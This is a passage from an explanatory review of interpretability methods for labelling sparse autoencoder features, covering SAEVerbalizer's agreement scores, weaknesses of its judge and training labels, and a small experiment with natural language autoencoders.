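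This filter removes many bad labels, but it also favours simple features. The judge is instructed to look at the strongest token and its immediate role, and not to reward labels that describe only the topic of a sentence. Each excerpt extends no more than 18 tokens on either side of that token. A feature for a situation that develops over a page would rarely pass the filter, so the model gets little training in describing one.

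#### Agreement on unseen features

The researchers used Qwen3 30B to check whether each new label agreed with the Neuronpedia label on features held back from training. For the best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, the labels agreed for 52.3% of 1,000 features that met the training standard and 56.1% of 1,000 that met a stricter one. Before training, the model's answers agreed for less than 2%, so it learned to read directions it had never encountered. The highest figure, 80.5%, comes from 200 low-numbered features, where good labels are more common.

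Agreement falls in deeper layers. With 12,000 training labels, it was 48.1% in layer 16 and 24.5% in layer 53. Features in deeper layers may be more abstract, but the model also has fewer layers left to turn the direction into words, and each layer has its own dictionary. The study can't separate these possible causes.

The more serious problem is that the judge's definition of agreement is too broad. The judge is instructed to answer yes if one label is a subset or superset of the other, or if the two have a "strong direct logical/contextual association". Under this rule, "return" agrees with "'return' in legal text", and "words beginning with 'sta'" agrees with the same label plus its exception. The score therefore can't show whether the method captures compositional conditions. It also penalises broad labels less than detection does, because detection lowers a broad label's score if the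 test includes a counterexample.

The researchers also added two directions at once. The directions for river names and overflowing produced "river overflow", and those for love and coffee produced "love of coffee". In these selected cases the model could combine two concepts into one phrase, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can find the hidden condition of a single feature.

### Do the old labels' errors carry over?

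The researchers acknowledge that the model may inherit errors from its training labels. This probably depends on the kind of error. An isolated mistake should do little harm, because the model learns what directions mean from thousands of other labels. In two cases, the model's label is at least as good as the original. It labelled the "forever" feature "forever", where Neuronpedia's label is too abstract, and it shortened "Gu followed by letters or syllables" to "gu- prefix".

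A mistake shared by most of the old labels is harder to avoid. If explainers usually name a word and leave out its context, the model will learn to do the same. The filter can't remove such labels, because it compares them only with text that activates the feature.

The training labels also may not match the model's input. The model is given a feature's decoder direction, which determines what the feature adds to the activations, but most of the labels describe the text that makes the feature fire. *From Input to Output* studied 215 Gemma features with reliable descriptions of both the effect and the activating text, and found that the two expressed the same concept in only 29% of them. Training on the old labels may therefore teach the model to guess a feature's usual input from its direction and ignore what the direction does.

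He and colleagues independently developed a similar method, but also trained the model to prefer some labels over others, based partly on feature activations. These activations can correct the model without relying on older labels. However, their main test uses only sentences written to activate the feature strongly, so, like SAGE's generative test, it can't show that a label is too narrow.

SAEVerbalizer's clear advantage is that, once trained, it needs only a direction and a short prompt to label each new feature. The version trained on one dictionary also worked on a smaller dictionary for the same layer, with agreement of 56% to 66%. With a simple linear map, it could also label features of a smaller Gemma model. Agreement there was 17% to 39%, slightly higher than for a version trained on the smaller model itself.

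### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), released in 2026, need no feature labels for training. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Better descriptions allow closer reconstructions. A sparse autoencoder also encodes and rebuilds an activation vector, but its intermediate form is a list of feature activations instead of text.

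An NLA learns to describe the model's whole activation at one token, to which many features contribute. Neuronpedia now offers labels made by giving the verbaliser a single feature's direction, a method it calls "super unscientific". The labels can look reasonable, but the verbaliser did not learn to describe lone directions.

A small 2026 experiment tested a less direct method on 40 random features from layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. The NLA described the model's activation at the strongest token in each of a feature's top five excerpts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the five descriptions and wrote a label for what they had in common. For comparison, it also wrote labels from the same excerpts in the usual way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored both sets of labels by detection and fuzzing, using each feature's sixth to fifteenth strongest excerpts and excerpts from other features.

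Both sets scored close to chance. The experiment is poor evidence against NLAs in particular, since the standard method failed too. The result also conflicts with Paulo and colleagues' results, where one-pass labels reached median detection scores of 74% to 83%. A weak scorer can't explain the difference, because the scorer here, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is much stronger than the Llama 3.1 70B they used. The experiment's author attributed the low scores to the choice of excerpts, since labels written from the top five may not fit the next ten. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Paulo and colleagues' labels from top examples scored 72% even on much weaker activations.

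The features themselves are a more likely cause. In SAEVerbalizer's hand check of a dictionary for layer 31 of the same model, 77.5% of the features had no coherent pattern. Suppose the same is true in layer 41, and that labels score 50% for those features and 90% for the rest. The average would then be

$$0.775 \times 50\% + 0.225 \times 90\% = 59\%$$

One feature from the experiment fits this explanation. Its three strongest excerpts are about selling things on Redbubble, an online marketplace. The fourth seems to come from a shop that sells honey, the seventh is a note about bug fixes, and the eighth is about an Indian bandit. The standard label named Redbubble, and the NLA label described guides to selling products online. No one could have predicted the excerpt about the bandit from either label.

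If only 22.5% of the features are coherent, a better method could have shown an advantage on only about nine in the sample. The labels written from excerpts often named concrete things, such as currency symbols or Cyrillic verb endings, while the NLA labels more often described structure, such as "truncated phrases requiring completion". NLA descriptions might therefore capture abstract properties that an explainer misses in the text. But each description covers everything active at a token, so what five descriptions share may come from other features that tend to fire in the same places. A fair test would start with features that people have already found to be coherent and abstract, and would include near misses.
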